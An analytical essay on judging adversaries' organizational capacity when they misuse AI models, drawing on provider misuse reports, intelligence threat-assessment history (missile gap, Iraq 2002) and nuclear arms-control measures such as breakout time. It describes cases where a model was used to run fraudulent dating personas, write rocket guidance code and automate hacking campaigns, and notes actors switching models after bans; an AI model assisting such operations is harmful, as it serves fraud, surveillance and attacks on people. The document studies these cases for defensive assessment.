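Suppose an official has to brief a superior every morning on what the foreign press is writing about the government. One day the official pastes ten articles into a model and asks for a summary. This saves the official an afternoon, and the only lasting result is one briefing.

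The official then saves the instructions that worked, which set the layout, the approved terms, and the rules for scoring each article's sensitivity. The next briefing takes minutes and looks like the last one. After that, the official has the model write a program that fetches the articles, sends them for analysis and formats the result, so the number of articles no longer depends on the official's time. The Chinese contractor with the version-controlled manual had reached this point, and its system processed from 15 to more than 30 foreign articles a day.

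So far the work depends on one official. Once that official writes a manual that lets a colleague produce the briefing without help, the office can continue the work even if the official falls ill or gets promoted. A local state security bureau in China wrote such a manual for its own daily briefings and included the instructions to give Claude.

Finally, a supervisor starts to manage the work by setting a daily quota, checking samples and comparing staff. In the Central African radio operation, the managers used Claude to score their staff's articles and recommend whom to keep. Measurement lets a manager notice when quality drops and respond, and it provides figures to show whoever controls the budget.

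Each step removes a reason the work might stop. Written instructions make up for a bad memory, software saves time, a manual lets the work continue after an employee leaves, and supervision guards against carelessness. A group can also stall at any step, for example if nobody reads the manual.

Evidence of one group going through the whole sequence is harder to find. Anthropic presents three Chinese cases of "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing dissent, as a progression from one person working by hand to an automated workflow in a state bureau. But the cases involved three different users, so they show that groups are at different stages, but not whether any of them moved from one stage to the next.

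Many groups also had procedures and managers long before they had AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the actors the company banned repeatedly added AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. A model may speed up one job in a scam center that already has scripts, shifts and supervisors, but leave the organization much the same.

### What a thousand prompts leave behind

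The number of prompts a group sends is a poor guide to the capacity it gains. Two groups might each send 1,000 prompts in a month. The first asks for 1,000 social media posts and publishes them all. The second uses 600 prompts to build software that gathers news, drafts posts and schedules them, 100 to write a manual, and only 300 to write posts.

At the end of the month, the second group has published less than a third as much as the first. But if the provider closes both accounts, the first group has no more capability than it started with, while the second still has its software, its manual and people who know how to use them. It needs only to connect another model.

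A group that loses access to one model can usually switch to another. Klein told Axios that some actors had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement caused them too much friction. The Malian surveillance platform already ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work with Claude but left the platform in place. The substitute may be worse, and procedures written for one model may work badly with another. So a group's lasting gain is what it could still do with the best replacement it could realistically get.

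Measures based on volume can't separate the two groups either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines the "volume uplift" from AI in cyberattacks as

volume uplift = (attempts with AI × actors with AI) ÷ (attempts without AI × actors without AI)

Suppose that without AI, 10 groups would each make 20 attempts a year, and that with AI, 15 groups would each make 40. The uplift is 600 ÷ 200, or 3. This ratio helps defenders estimate how many more attacks to expect. But it is the same whether the extra attempts come from a short burst of activity or from permanent units, which are much more likely to still be operating next year.

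### Why capacity deserves attention

Judging capacity is attractive mainly because it can give early warning. Anthropic found a team in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The team assigned one copy of the model to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. It test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the team asked Claude why.

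The rocket in this case hurt nobody, as far as Anthropic reports. The case is much more serious when judged by capacity than by harm, because the team could write software, test it and investigate its own failures. The team had also built a simulation toolkit that works offline and does not depend on Claude.

An adversary's growing capacity doesn't always give early warning. In one of the suspected ShinyHunters break-ins, the thieves went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Someone who steals that quickly may never need a manual or a second employee. Capacity is a better guide to slow work, such as weapons development, surveillance and long propaganda campaigns.

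Capacity can also serve many later operations, including ones its owners have not thought of yet. The French advertising agency with 70 fake news sites changed its political position to suit whoever was paying. An investigator who rates each of its campaigns separately will miss that the next customer gets a network that already works.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a campaign takes 40 hours of work by hand. An automated system takes 300 hours to build, and each campaign then takes 2 hours. For n campaigns, the system saves labor when

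300 + 2n < 40n

which is true from the eighth campaign onward. Fifty campaigns would take 400 hours with the system and 2,000 without it. The first few campaigns may look like a waste of effort, and they may do no harm at all, but the investment makes sense if the group plans to continue. Anthropic makes a similar point about hacking. Automation lowers the cost of each attack and leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so attackers can afford to go after targets that were previously not worth the trouble.

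Looking at the organization can also expose misuse in which each request seems harmless. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look up suppliers, ask for price quotes and draft tender documents. Anthropic found these requests "individually mundane", and investigators saw a scheme for getting restricted goods into Russia only when they put the requests together.

A Chinese company's dating apps are an even better example. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks. Any one conversation looked like ordinary role-play with a chatbot. The company made these conversations part of a fraud by advertising the matches as human, charging users for messages and hiring real people to make occasional video calls. To understand the case, an investigator has to look at how the company divided the work.

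Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian make a related argument about openly violent groups in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They warn that analysts who focus exclusively on spectacular attacks may misunderstand how terrorist movements survive and expand. Many extremist groups need money more urgently than exotic weapons, because they have to support their members, buy equipment and stay in contact. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to matter most in areas such as propaganda, recruitment and "organizational maintenance".

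But Byman and Subrahmanian also write that AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure". Advanced operations need trust, money, coordination and practical experience, and many attacks fail because the attackers are nervous or incompetent. They therefore expect a modest improvement among less capable actors, not a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks. They make a good case for studying the organization, though they doubt that AI can supply the hardest parts of one.

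### What existing measures cover

Anthropic looks for speed, scale and depth as signs of uplift. Speed is the easiest to observe, for instance in the hours between a break-in and a theft. Scale includes one operator handling dozens of victims in parallel. Anthropic does not define depth closely, but it seems to mean how thoroughly an actor can work through a target or a technical problem. All three could be high in a single burst of activity that leaves nothing lasting behind, so judging misuse also requires considering how long the gain will last.

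Anthropic also warns that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". Several of the most serious break-ins in its September 2026 report came from operations in which a human directed every step. Organization is separate from both. One person can run a swarm of autonomous agents that would end when they lost interest, and a ministry can run a large, durable program in which people still approve every document.

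The closest thing to a published capacity scale is Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the score and applies it to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. An account gets up to 35 points for threat, which includes the user's intent and skill. It gets up to 35 more for "vulnerability", meaning how far the model can enable the harm and how risky the interface is. The last 30 points are for actual or potential impact.

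Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose a criminal has used Claude to write working malware, but there is no sign of a victim. If the case scores 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, its total is 60 rather than 0. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that such cases would still get attention, and they accept that the total does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

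Their results suggest that the way an attacker arranges the work matters more than the number of techniques used. The correlation between an account's score and its range of techniques was only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. A suspected state espionage group got the maximum score of 100 with about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in the system it had built around Claude, which carried out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. But the score includes investigators' own judgments, so it partly reflects what impressed them. It also covers only hacking and does not count staff replaced, procedures written or the ability to carry on when someone leaves.

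In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, CSIS intern Carter Musheno offers a useful correction to any such score, which is to ask which bottleneck a model removes and for whom. Musheno pictures a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible, and a ladder to it made of an actor's money, skills, staff and equipment. AI adds some rungs, and their value depends on which ones the actor already had. Machine translation does little for a ministry with fifty translators, but it may let a group with none reach a whole country.

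Musheno's examples from biology also show how far a written procedure can be from a working routine. In one study, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 people found that using models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task. Newer models may do better, but writing a protocol and carrying it out are different abilities, and an analyst who finds a manual in someone's files has evidence only of the first.

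The method works best when there is a specific harm to measure the distance to. It therefore suits a weapon better than a propaganda office, which may have a new target every month.

Other measures cover parts of the problem:

- *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring harmful uplift against the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. It also points out that AI companies measure this in incompatible ways.
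- Recorded Future's *AI Malware* has a five-level maturity model, but it rates the malware and not the people behind it.
- APSC's *Capability Review Framework* (2025), from the Australian Public Service Commission, rates government agencies on 20 elements of organizational capability. The reviewers interview staff, hold workshops and read internal documents, with the agency's cooperation.

Adversaries won't let reviewers inspect their organizations, but leaked documents can sometimes provide similar evidence. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) uses more than 3,000 leaked documents to assess the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian organizations behind Doppelgänger. It concludes that people had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the agency had exploited the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. Someone looking only at the campaign's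 effects would have missed the agency's success. The paper assesses only one organization, however, and there appears to be no published scale for comparing adversaries that rates their staffing, routines and standing programs together.

### Ordinary office work

The obvious objection is that normal offices show nearly all the same signs of capacity. Charities translate leaflets, banks write manuals, and newspapers have editors who approve copy. If we judged by routines alone, a well-run hospital would look more alarming than a lone forger. The operator in Kenya used the same template, word for word, to write political tweets and to advertise shops.

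This objection is right, so an analyst has to establish an organization's mission and intent before counting its capacity against it. The best evidence is often what people write for their colleagues. The Moscow procurement manager's briefings to a director described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The work itself can also be enough evidence when it is hard to think of an innocent reason for it. For example, one police academy student in China had Claude help produce a report that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring or coercive questioning.

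Secrecy is weaker evidence, since people in countries a provider doesn't serve may hide their location to do innocent work. A link to a malicious group is not enough either. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team developing a swarm of attack drones, but eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work. Counting all nine as part of a weapons program would greatly exaggerate its size.

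Biology is harder still, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even an honest account from the scientists might not reveal what the research is for, because they may not know their organization's mission. The Soviet program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

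Anthropic also observes that openly malicious requests are often a sign of an unsophisticated user. Evidence of intent will therefore tend to be clearest for the least capable groups. Requiring proof of intent avoids accusing innocent organizations, but it also misses some of the most competent adversaries.

This drawback is acceptable when judging organizations, but not when judging everything a model can produce. Guru and colleagues want a case to score highly, even with no sign of bad intent, if an inexperienced user who is experimenting accidentally creates a working program that could spread from computer to computer. This is sensible because the program is dangerous whoever has it. An efficient office, however, is dangerous only because of its purpose, so intent has to come first when judging an organization, even if it is just one factor among several when judging a dangerous tool.

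In the Malian case, the consultant asked Claude to remove the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number. That request is better evidence of the mission than the platform's size, since a lawful police system might also cover every mobile network in a country.

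## How intelligence analysts assess an adversary's capability

Intelligence agencies weighed capability and intent together long before chatbots were misused. The US National Security Act defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organizations and people, and Australian law uses almost the same words.

### Capability times intent

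In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer published an article on disarmament that contained a formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

A shorter version, "threat equals capability times intent", became common among defense analysts. Greenhough traces it to page 94 of Singer's article in *The origin of threat assessment*. According to Vandepeer's *Rethinking Threat* (2011), intelligence agencies thought this way well before Singer described it in 1958, and they have changed their approach little since.

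Some analysts use the formula literally, scoring capability and intent from 0 to 10 and multiplying them to get a threat score out of 100. Britain could destroy most large American cities with its nuclear missiles, so an American analyst might score its capability at 9. Its intent to do so scores 0, so the threat score is also 0. Someone who wants to destroy a city but has only a kitchen knife also scores close to 0, because their capability is so low. A group that scores 5 on both gets 25, while a group that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other gets 9.

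Multiplying capability by intent also means that the same gain in capability raises the threat score more for a group with stronger intent. Suppose a model raises two groups' capability from 3 to 5. If one group's intent is 9 and the other's is 1, the first group's threat score rises from 27 to 45, while the second's rises from 3 to 5.

These scores are guesses, and an analyst who reports only their product leaves out information a government needs to decide what to do. A capability of 9 and an intent of 1 give the same product as a capability of 1 and an intent of 9. In the first case the government should watch for a change of leadership, and in the second it should keep the group from getting weapons.

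Singer hoped to reduce the capability term by having countries hand their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat fell instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed. Most of the missiles, which had taken decades to build, were still there.

The usual argument for giving capability more weight than intent is that capability changes more slowly. A government can change its mind overnight, but it needs years to build a submarine fleet. Submarines can also be photographed, while a leader's plans may exist only in the leader's head. A defense ministry buying equipment for the next 20 years can't assume that a friendly neighbor will stay friendly, so it looks at what the neighbor could do. The drawback is that every strong country starts to look like a threat, and neighbors who reason the same way may arm themselves in response.

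The formula works best for states. Vandepeer argues that it is too simple for terrorists and other non-state groups, and tests it on the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bali bombings of 2002 and the London bombings of 2005. In London, four men with homemade bombs killed 52 people, though their capability would have been close to zero if measured in soldiers and equipment.

### Counting an army

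Analysts build up the capability term in the formula from several parts. For an army, they start with the order of battle, a list of the enemy's units that gives each one's commander, location, number of soldiers and equipment. They then correct the list for readiness. A brigade listed with 4,000 soldiers and 100 tanks may have only 2,500 trained soldiers, 60 working tanks and enough fuel for three days.

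US military doctrine lists five direct measures of capability: order of battle, leadership and command, readiness for the mission, the ability to keep fighting, and technical sophistication. Analysts also look at what supports an army from outside, such as its country's power supply, arms industry and hospitals.

A weakness in one part of an army can cancel out strength in the rest, and often nobody finds out how capable the army is until it fights. In February 2022, many Western analysts expected Russia to take Kyiv within days. They knew fairly well how many units Russia had massed on the border, but they overrated its logistics and command.

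An analyst can draw up a similar list for a hacking group or a propaganda office: its teams, the people in each, their tools, and which tools still work. The providers' misuse reports contain some of this information, but seldom enough to complete the list.

### The parts of a cyber force

Smeets (2022) writes in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* that more than 40 states have publicly set up some form of military cyber command, and at least a dozen more plan to. Relatively few of the existing commands have been seen carrying out attacks. To explain this gap, Smeets divides a cyber force into five components: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organization.

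People come first in the assessment, and most of their jobs are not hacking. A cyber command needs developers, testers, system administrators, linguists, lawyers, strategists, specialists who choose targets, analysts who understand how people in the target organization will react, and staff to register accounts and buy things. For example, lawyers helped write the mission checklist for a 2016 American operation against Islamic State's use of the internet.

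An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The most famous kind, a zero-day, uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Smeets thinks governments and commentators focus too much on zero-days, because attackers who know their target well can often get in through flaws that the maker has announced but the victim hasn't fixed.

Attackers use some infrastructure to run a particular operation, and they generally abandon it if the operation fails. The rest, such as databases of possible targets and practice networks for training and testing, is for preparation, and attackers keep it for years. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure for targeting people involved in the 2016 US presidential election.

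Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, needed all of this at once. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets describes how the attackers mapped the Iranian plant and rebuilt its equipment, using centrifuges that had belonged to Libya, to test their code. They needed nuclear scientists on the team, and a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic gathered information about the machines.

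A country can have a cyber command but little ability to use it because of how the command is organized. German and Dutch cyber commands need a parliamentary mandate before they can attack anyone, and they can't operate in peacetime. Smeets told Hear This Idea that talented hackers may not want to stay in a unit that never hacks. Like an untrained brigade, these commands look more capable on an organization chart than they are.

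AI affects the five components unevenly. The clearest change may be in exploits. A 2016 study by Jason Healey of Columbia University, which Smeets cites, estimated that the US government was keeping "probably dozens" of zero-days a year. In 2026 Anthropic found that the hacking group in China's Hunan province, which included undergraduates, had used one automated workflow to produce more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. The figures are not strictly comparable, since some of the group's findings may be useless and the American figure counts only flaws that the government chose to keep. Even so, a few years ago that many in a month would have suggested a government program rather than a group like this one.

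Models can also translate, write tools and set up servers, but they can't pose as a mechanic inside a nuclear plant or supply a parliamentary mandate.

### Two scales for attackers who use AI

People who study AI risk have borrowed the idea of graded capability, mostly to specify which attackers they are worried about. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, defines five operational capacity (OC) levels for attackers who might try to steal a model. OC1 is an amateur attempt, OC2 is an opportunistic effort by a professional, OC3 covers crime syndicates and insiders, OC4 is a routine operation by a leading cyber power, and OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable of those powers.

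*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that RAND's OC levels take account of headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. An OC2 operation is one that a single person skilled in information security could carry out in a few weeks, with their own equipment and up to $10,000. RAND's benchmark for OC5 is 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

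The levels grade operations, so the same intelligence agency may run both OC4 and OC5 operations. They also measure an operation by the team it is comparable to. This amounts to counting in staff-equivalents, the number of unaided workers needed to produce the same output. RAND's benchmark for OC3 is ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. A single person whose AI agents did the work of those ten could in principle reach OC3.

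*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the 2025 work that defined "volume uplift", uses the OC levels to describe attackers in scenarios such as ransomware by an OC3 group and disruption of infrastructure by an OC4 group. It has nine scenarios and estimates four quantities for each one:

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

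Suppose 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $2 million of damage per success. Together they would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 25, attempts per group to 12, the chance of success to 6% and the damage per success to $2.2 million, the total almost doubles, to $39.6 million, even though none of these increases is more than a quarter.

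The model's estimates came from nine cybersecurity experts for one scenario and from language models playing experts for the rest. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which is sensible given their sources. The exercise does show that the capability level in a risk estimate specifies whose attempts, successes and damage are being estimated.

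Zhang's own scale, part of a master's project at Tsinghua University, is closer to the subject of organizational capacity. It rates an attacker on six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money, and the time the attacker is prepared to spend. The levels of organizational capacity are:

| Level | People | What the group has |
|---|---|---|
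| Siloed | 1 to 4 | One person or a small cluster does every job |
| Group | 4 to 12 | Informal leadership |
| Specialized | 12 to 30 | Defined roles and a few people who coordinate |
| Structured | 30 to 100 | Central command and a formal hierarchy |
| Institutional | 100 or more | Knowledge that outlasts individuals, and several lines of work at once |

The first four levels draw largely on an earlier study of 254 cases of terrorist organization between 1970 and 2007, but the fifth has no direct parallel in that research. Zhang argues that organization "sets a ceiling on operational ambition" because a large group with divided roles, unlike a lone expert, can recover from failures, pass on what it learns and pursue several projects at once.

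Rating the attributes separately stops an analyst from giving two very different attackers the same label, such as "moderately capable". One of Zhang's examples is a radicalized graduate student in microbiology who works alone and has little money but months to spare. Another is a gang of five criminals with decent funding and technical skill who know little about their targets and want to be paid within a week. A model might help the student with planning and the gang with research, so a company testing its model against one of them would learn little about the other. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI developers and found that many referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without explaining the terms, and three did not describe an attacker.

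### One hacktivist and 42 targets

Both scales rest on the assumption that attackers with more resources achieve more. Many investigators made the same assumption when they treated a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

Its best example is a French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with a political cause, who went after European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. This one person pursued 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some showing people's political opinions, as well as party donor lists, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors. The hacktivist then built a dark-web search engine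 covering tens of millions of rows of stolen data, which let anyone look up people linked to the targeted movement by name. The campaign lasted a month, and the hacktivist ran it using AI models through access stolen from paying customers.

By contrast, investigators counted more than 20 organizations targeted by a suspected Russian espionage group in the same report. Anthropic connects this group to a well-known state hacking operation. An analyst who knew only the number of targets and the quality of the custom software might have mistaken the hacktivist for the state group.

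The choice of targets was much more revealing. The Russian group went after Ukrainian ministries and makers of drone parts, and broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. Anthropic concludes that state hackers now differ from other attackers mainly in their intent. This is a problem for anyone using Singer's formula, because intent was always the harder term to estimate, and investigators often inferred it from who the attacker was.

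The claim is a little too strong. Anthropic cites "tradecraft", along with targeting, when it links the Russian group to the state, so how people work is still some evidence of who they are. Sophistication was never a perfect guide either. In 2015 a hacktivist known as Phineas Fisher, who claimed to work alone, broke into the Italian spyware company Hacking Team and published its internal files. Anthropic's judgment that campaigns like these would until recently have needed many skilled operators is plausible, but it has no record of what the hacktivist it describes could have done without a model.

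Organizational structures that used to require a certain number of people no longer do. The hacktivist belongs at the bottom of Zhang's scale, but the campaign had the divided roles of a group of 12 or more, because some AI agents scouted targets while others reviewed code and checked findings. The Hunan group's saved instructions and parallel lines of work are features that Zhang associates with an institution of at least 100 people.

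The time people have available still puts some limits on what an adversary can do. In the operations that Anthropic describes, humans remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to profit from them, and one person can make only so many of these decisions in a day. The Hunan group targeted roughly fifty organizations, including some foreign governments, but did hands-on work only against victims inside China. Its members may have chosen to do this, or they may not have had time for more.

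Small groups also find it hard to last. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans drew worldwide attention when they disrupted Belarus's railways around the time of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A few years later, Smeets wondered on the podcast Hear This Idea whether they were too small to keep up the momentum. Headcount is probably still a reasonable guide to whether a group will be attacking in two years, though it has become a poor guide to how many organizations the group can attack in a given month.

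This also weakens the old argument that capability deserves more weight than intent because it changes slowly. If one person can acquire in weeks what used to take a team years, an assessment of technical capability may go out of date as quickly as an assessment of intent. The part of capability that now changes slowly is the organization, meaning trusted colleagues, a steady budget, and people who can take over when someone leaves.

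### The missile gap

Even when capability changed slowly, analysts sometimes badly misjudged it. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The following year, US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1961 or 1962. American politicians began to speak of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

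In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, US agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four.

The analysts had been right that Soviet engineers could build the missile. But they worked out how many the factories could produce and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would order that many, which made their estimate of capability depend on an assumption about intent. The first missile was huge, slow to fuel and needed enormous launch sites, so the leaders built very few and waited for a better one.

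Other pressures raised the estimate. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts could not rule out missiles in the rest. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would get much of the money for a response, consistently gave the highest estimates.

Readers of misuse reports can make the same mistake when they learn that a propaganda office has software that can write 10,000 articles a day. That figure is what the software could produce if someone paid for it, checked the results and had a use for that many articles.

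### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In an October 2002 national estimate, US intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had probably stockpiled 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. They also judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program.

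After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of American, British and Australian investigators, searched the country for more than a year. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. The team found some chemical shells from before 1991, but no stockpile and no sign that Iraq had resumed production.

They also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to restore these programs once international sanctions ended. The analysts had therefore been roughly right about his intent but wrong about his capability, partly because they inferred capability from intent. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, had lied to inspectors and plainly wanted such weapons, so ambiguous evidence looked like proof that he had them. Singer's formula multiplies separate estimates of capability and intent, so an analyst who derives one from the other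 counts the same suspicion twice.

The evidence was also old and thin. UN inspectors had left in 1998 and did not return until after the estimate was finished. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted to making up the story. Most agencies concluded that some aluminum tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for ordinary rockets. A Senate inquiry in 2004 criticized analysts for "layering", or building new judgments on earlier ones without carrying over the doubts about them.

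Underestimating an adversary's capability can be as serious as overestimating it. The West learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons program only from defectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was much further along than US intelligence had thought, which gave analysts reason to fear missing something again. But by 2002 they were treating a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, and by that reasoning no search could have cleared Iraq.

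### Confidence levels and competing hypotheses

One safeguard is to make analysts state how much they trust their own judgment. Since 2007, US intelligence standards have required them to explain the uncertainty in their assessments, and the current version separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. Confidence depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but much less confident about the chance for a coin that may be rigged.

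In a misuse case, an analyst might write that an operation is likely to resume within a year, and add that confidence in this judgment is low because it depends on the operators' own progress reports. A reader can then see what new evidence would help.

Attaching confidence labels to judgments does not by itself make the judgments reliable. The 2002 estimate on Iraq used such labels, expressing "high confidence" both that Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons and that US agencies were failing to detect parts of its programs. Reliable labels also require someone to check how many independent sources support a claim and how old those sources are.

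The other well-known safeguard is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA well before the Iraq estimate. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and judges how well it fits each explanation. Evidence that fits them all doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is often not the one with the most evidence for it.

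Applied to the French-speaking hacktivist, a simple version might look like this:

| Evidence | State agency | Criminal gang | Lone activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom-built software | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Break-ins at 14 or more organizations | Fits | Fits | Fits, with AI |
| Mostly political targets | Fits | Weak fit | Fits |
| Public search engine for a movement's supporters | Weak fit | Weak fit | Fits |

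Before AI agents, an analyst might have put "weak fit" in the last column of the first two rows. Those rows no longer distinguish the three explanations, so the assessment now depends on what the hacktivist chose to attack and what happened to the data. Even the final row is inconclusive, since a state agency could publish stolen data while posing as an activist.

For Iraq, the method would have required analysts to write down the explanation that Saddam had destroyed the weapons and was being evasive for other reasons, such as keeping Iran unsure whether he still had them. Most of the ambiguous evidence fitted that explanation too. Writing it down would have made "high confidence" difficult to defend, though it would not have proved that the weapons were gone.

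There is little evidence that the method makes analysts more accurate. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested it on working intelligence analysts. Those who had just learned the method did slightly worse on a probability problem than colleagues who used no particular method. Combining the judgments of several analysts improved accuracy substantially. Writing out the alternatives is still worthwhile because it shows other people which ones the analyst considered, but getting second and third opinions may do more to prevent another error like the missile gap.

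## How arms control judges a capability before it is used

Second opinions can improve an estimate of what an adversary can do, but people still have to decide how much capability is too much. Arms control negotiators try to decide this through treaty limits that apply before a weapon has hurt anyone.

Governments can't wait for harm before judging a nuclear program, because an arsenal may do none for decades and then kill a hundred thousand people in a day. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and has never used one in war, so a scale based on harm would give its arsenal a very low rating. Governments also have fewer ways to respond as a program advances. While a country is still collecting uranium, they can negotiate or impose sanctions. Once it has a bomb, they have to consider that it might use it.

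The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to catch a country while it is still gathering material. Its inspections, known as safeguards, aim to deter states "through the risk of early detection". The agency concedes that this deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify, but expects it to be stronger the more its inspectors can detect.

### The significant quantity

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors judge how serious missing nuclear material is by comparing it with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Both figures include material that would be lost in manufacturing.

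Inspectors also need to know how quickly they must notice missing material. The IAEA estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, which it calls the conversion time. The agency's traditional deadlines for noticing that a significant quantity has gone missing, called timeliness goals, roughly follow these times.

| Material | Conversion time | Traditional timeliness goal |
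|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

In the first row, the goal is longer than the conversion time, so a country could finish the metal parts before inspectors noticed the loss. But the conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the country has already built its factories, tested its processes and made all the other components of the bomb.

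The size of this unit is disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from an earlier report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. If that is right, a country could have enough for a bomb while inspectors still treated the loss as minor. The unit would still be useful for comparing countries and years, since everyone uses the same one.

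### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. It was central to the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. When the talks began, Iran's breakout time was a matter of weeks. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), American negotiators had instructions to extend it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. They were negotiating over how quickly Iran could gain a capability, and nobody had to prove that it intended to build a bomb.

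The basic calculation is short:

breakout time = enrichment work for one weapon ÷ enrichment capacity per year

Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90%. Engineers measure the effort of getting from one to the other in separative work units (SWU). Starting from natural uranium, one weapon takes about 5,000 SWU, according to the Washington Institute, a US research organization. The deal let Iran run 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching. If each one does 1 SWU a year, then

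5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 1) = 0.99 years, or about 12 months

With twice as many centrifuges, the result is

5,000 ÷ (10,120 × 1) = 0.49 years, or about 6 months

Doubling enrichment capacity halves the breakout time. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives a breakout time of 6.8 months for the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running in October 2015. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that Iran would have needed about 65,000 centrifuges to break out in four weeks with the small uranium stock the deal allowed.

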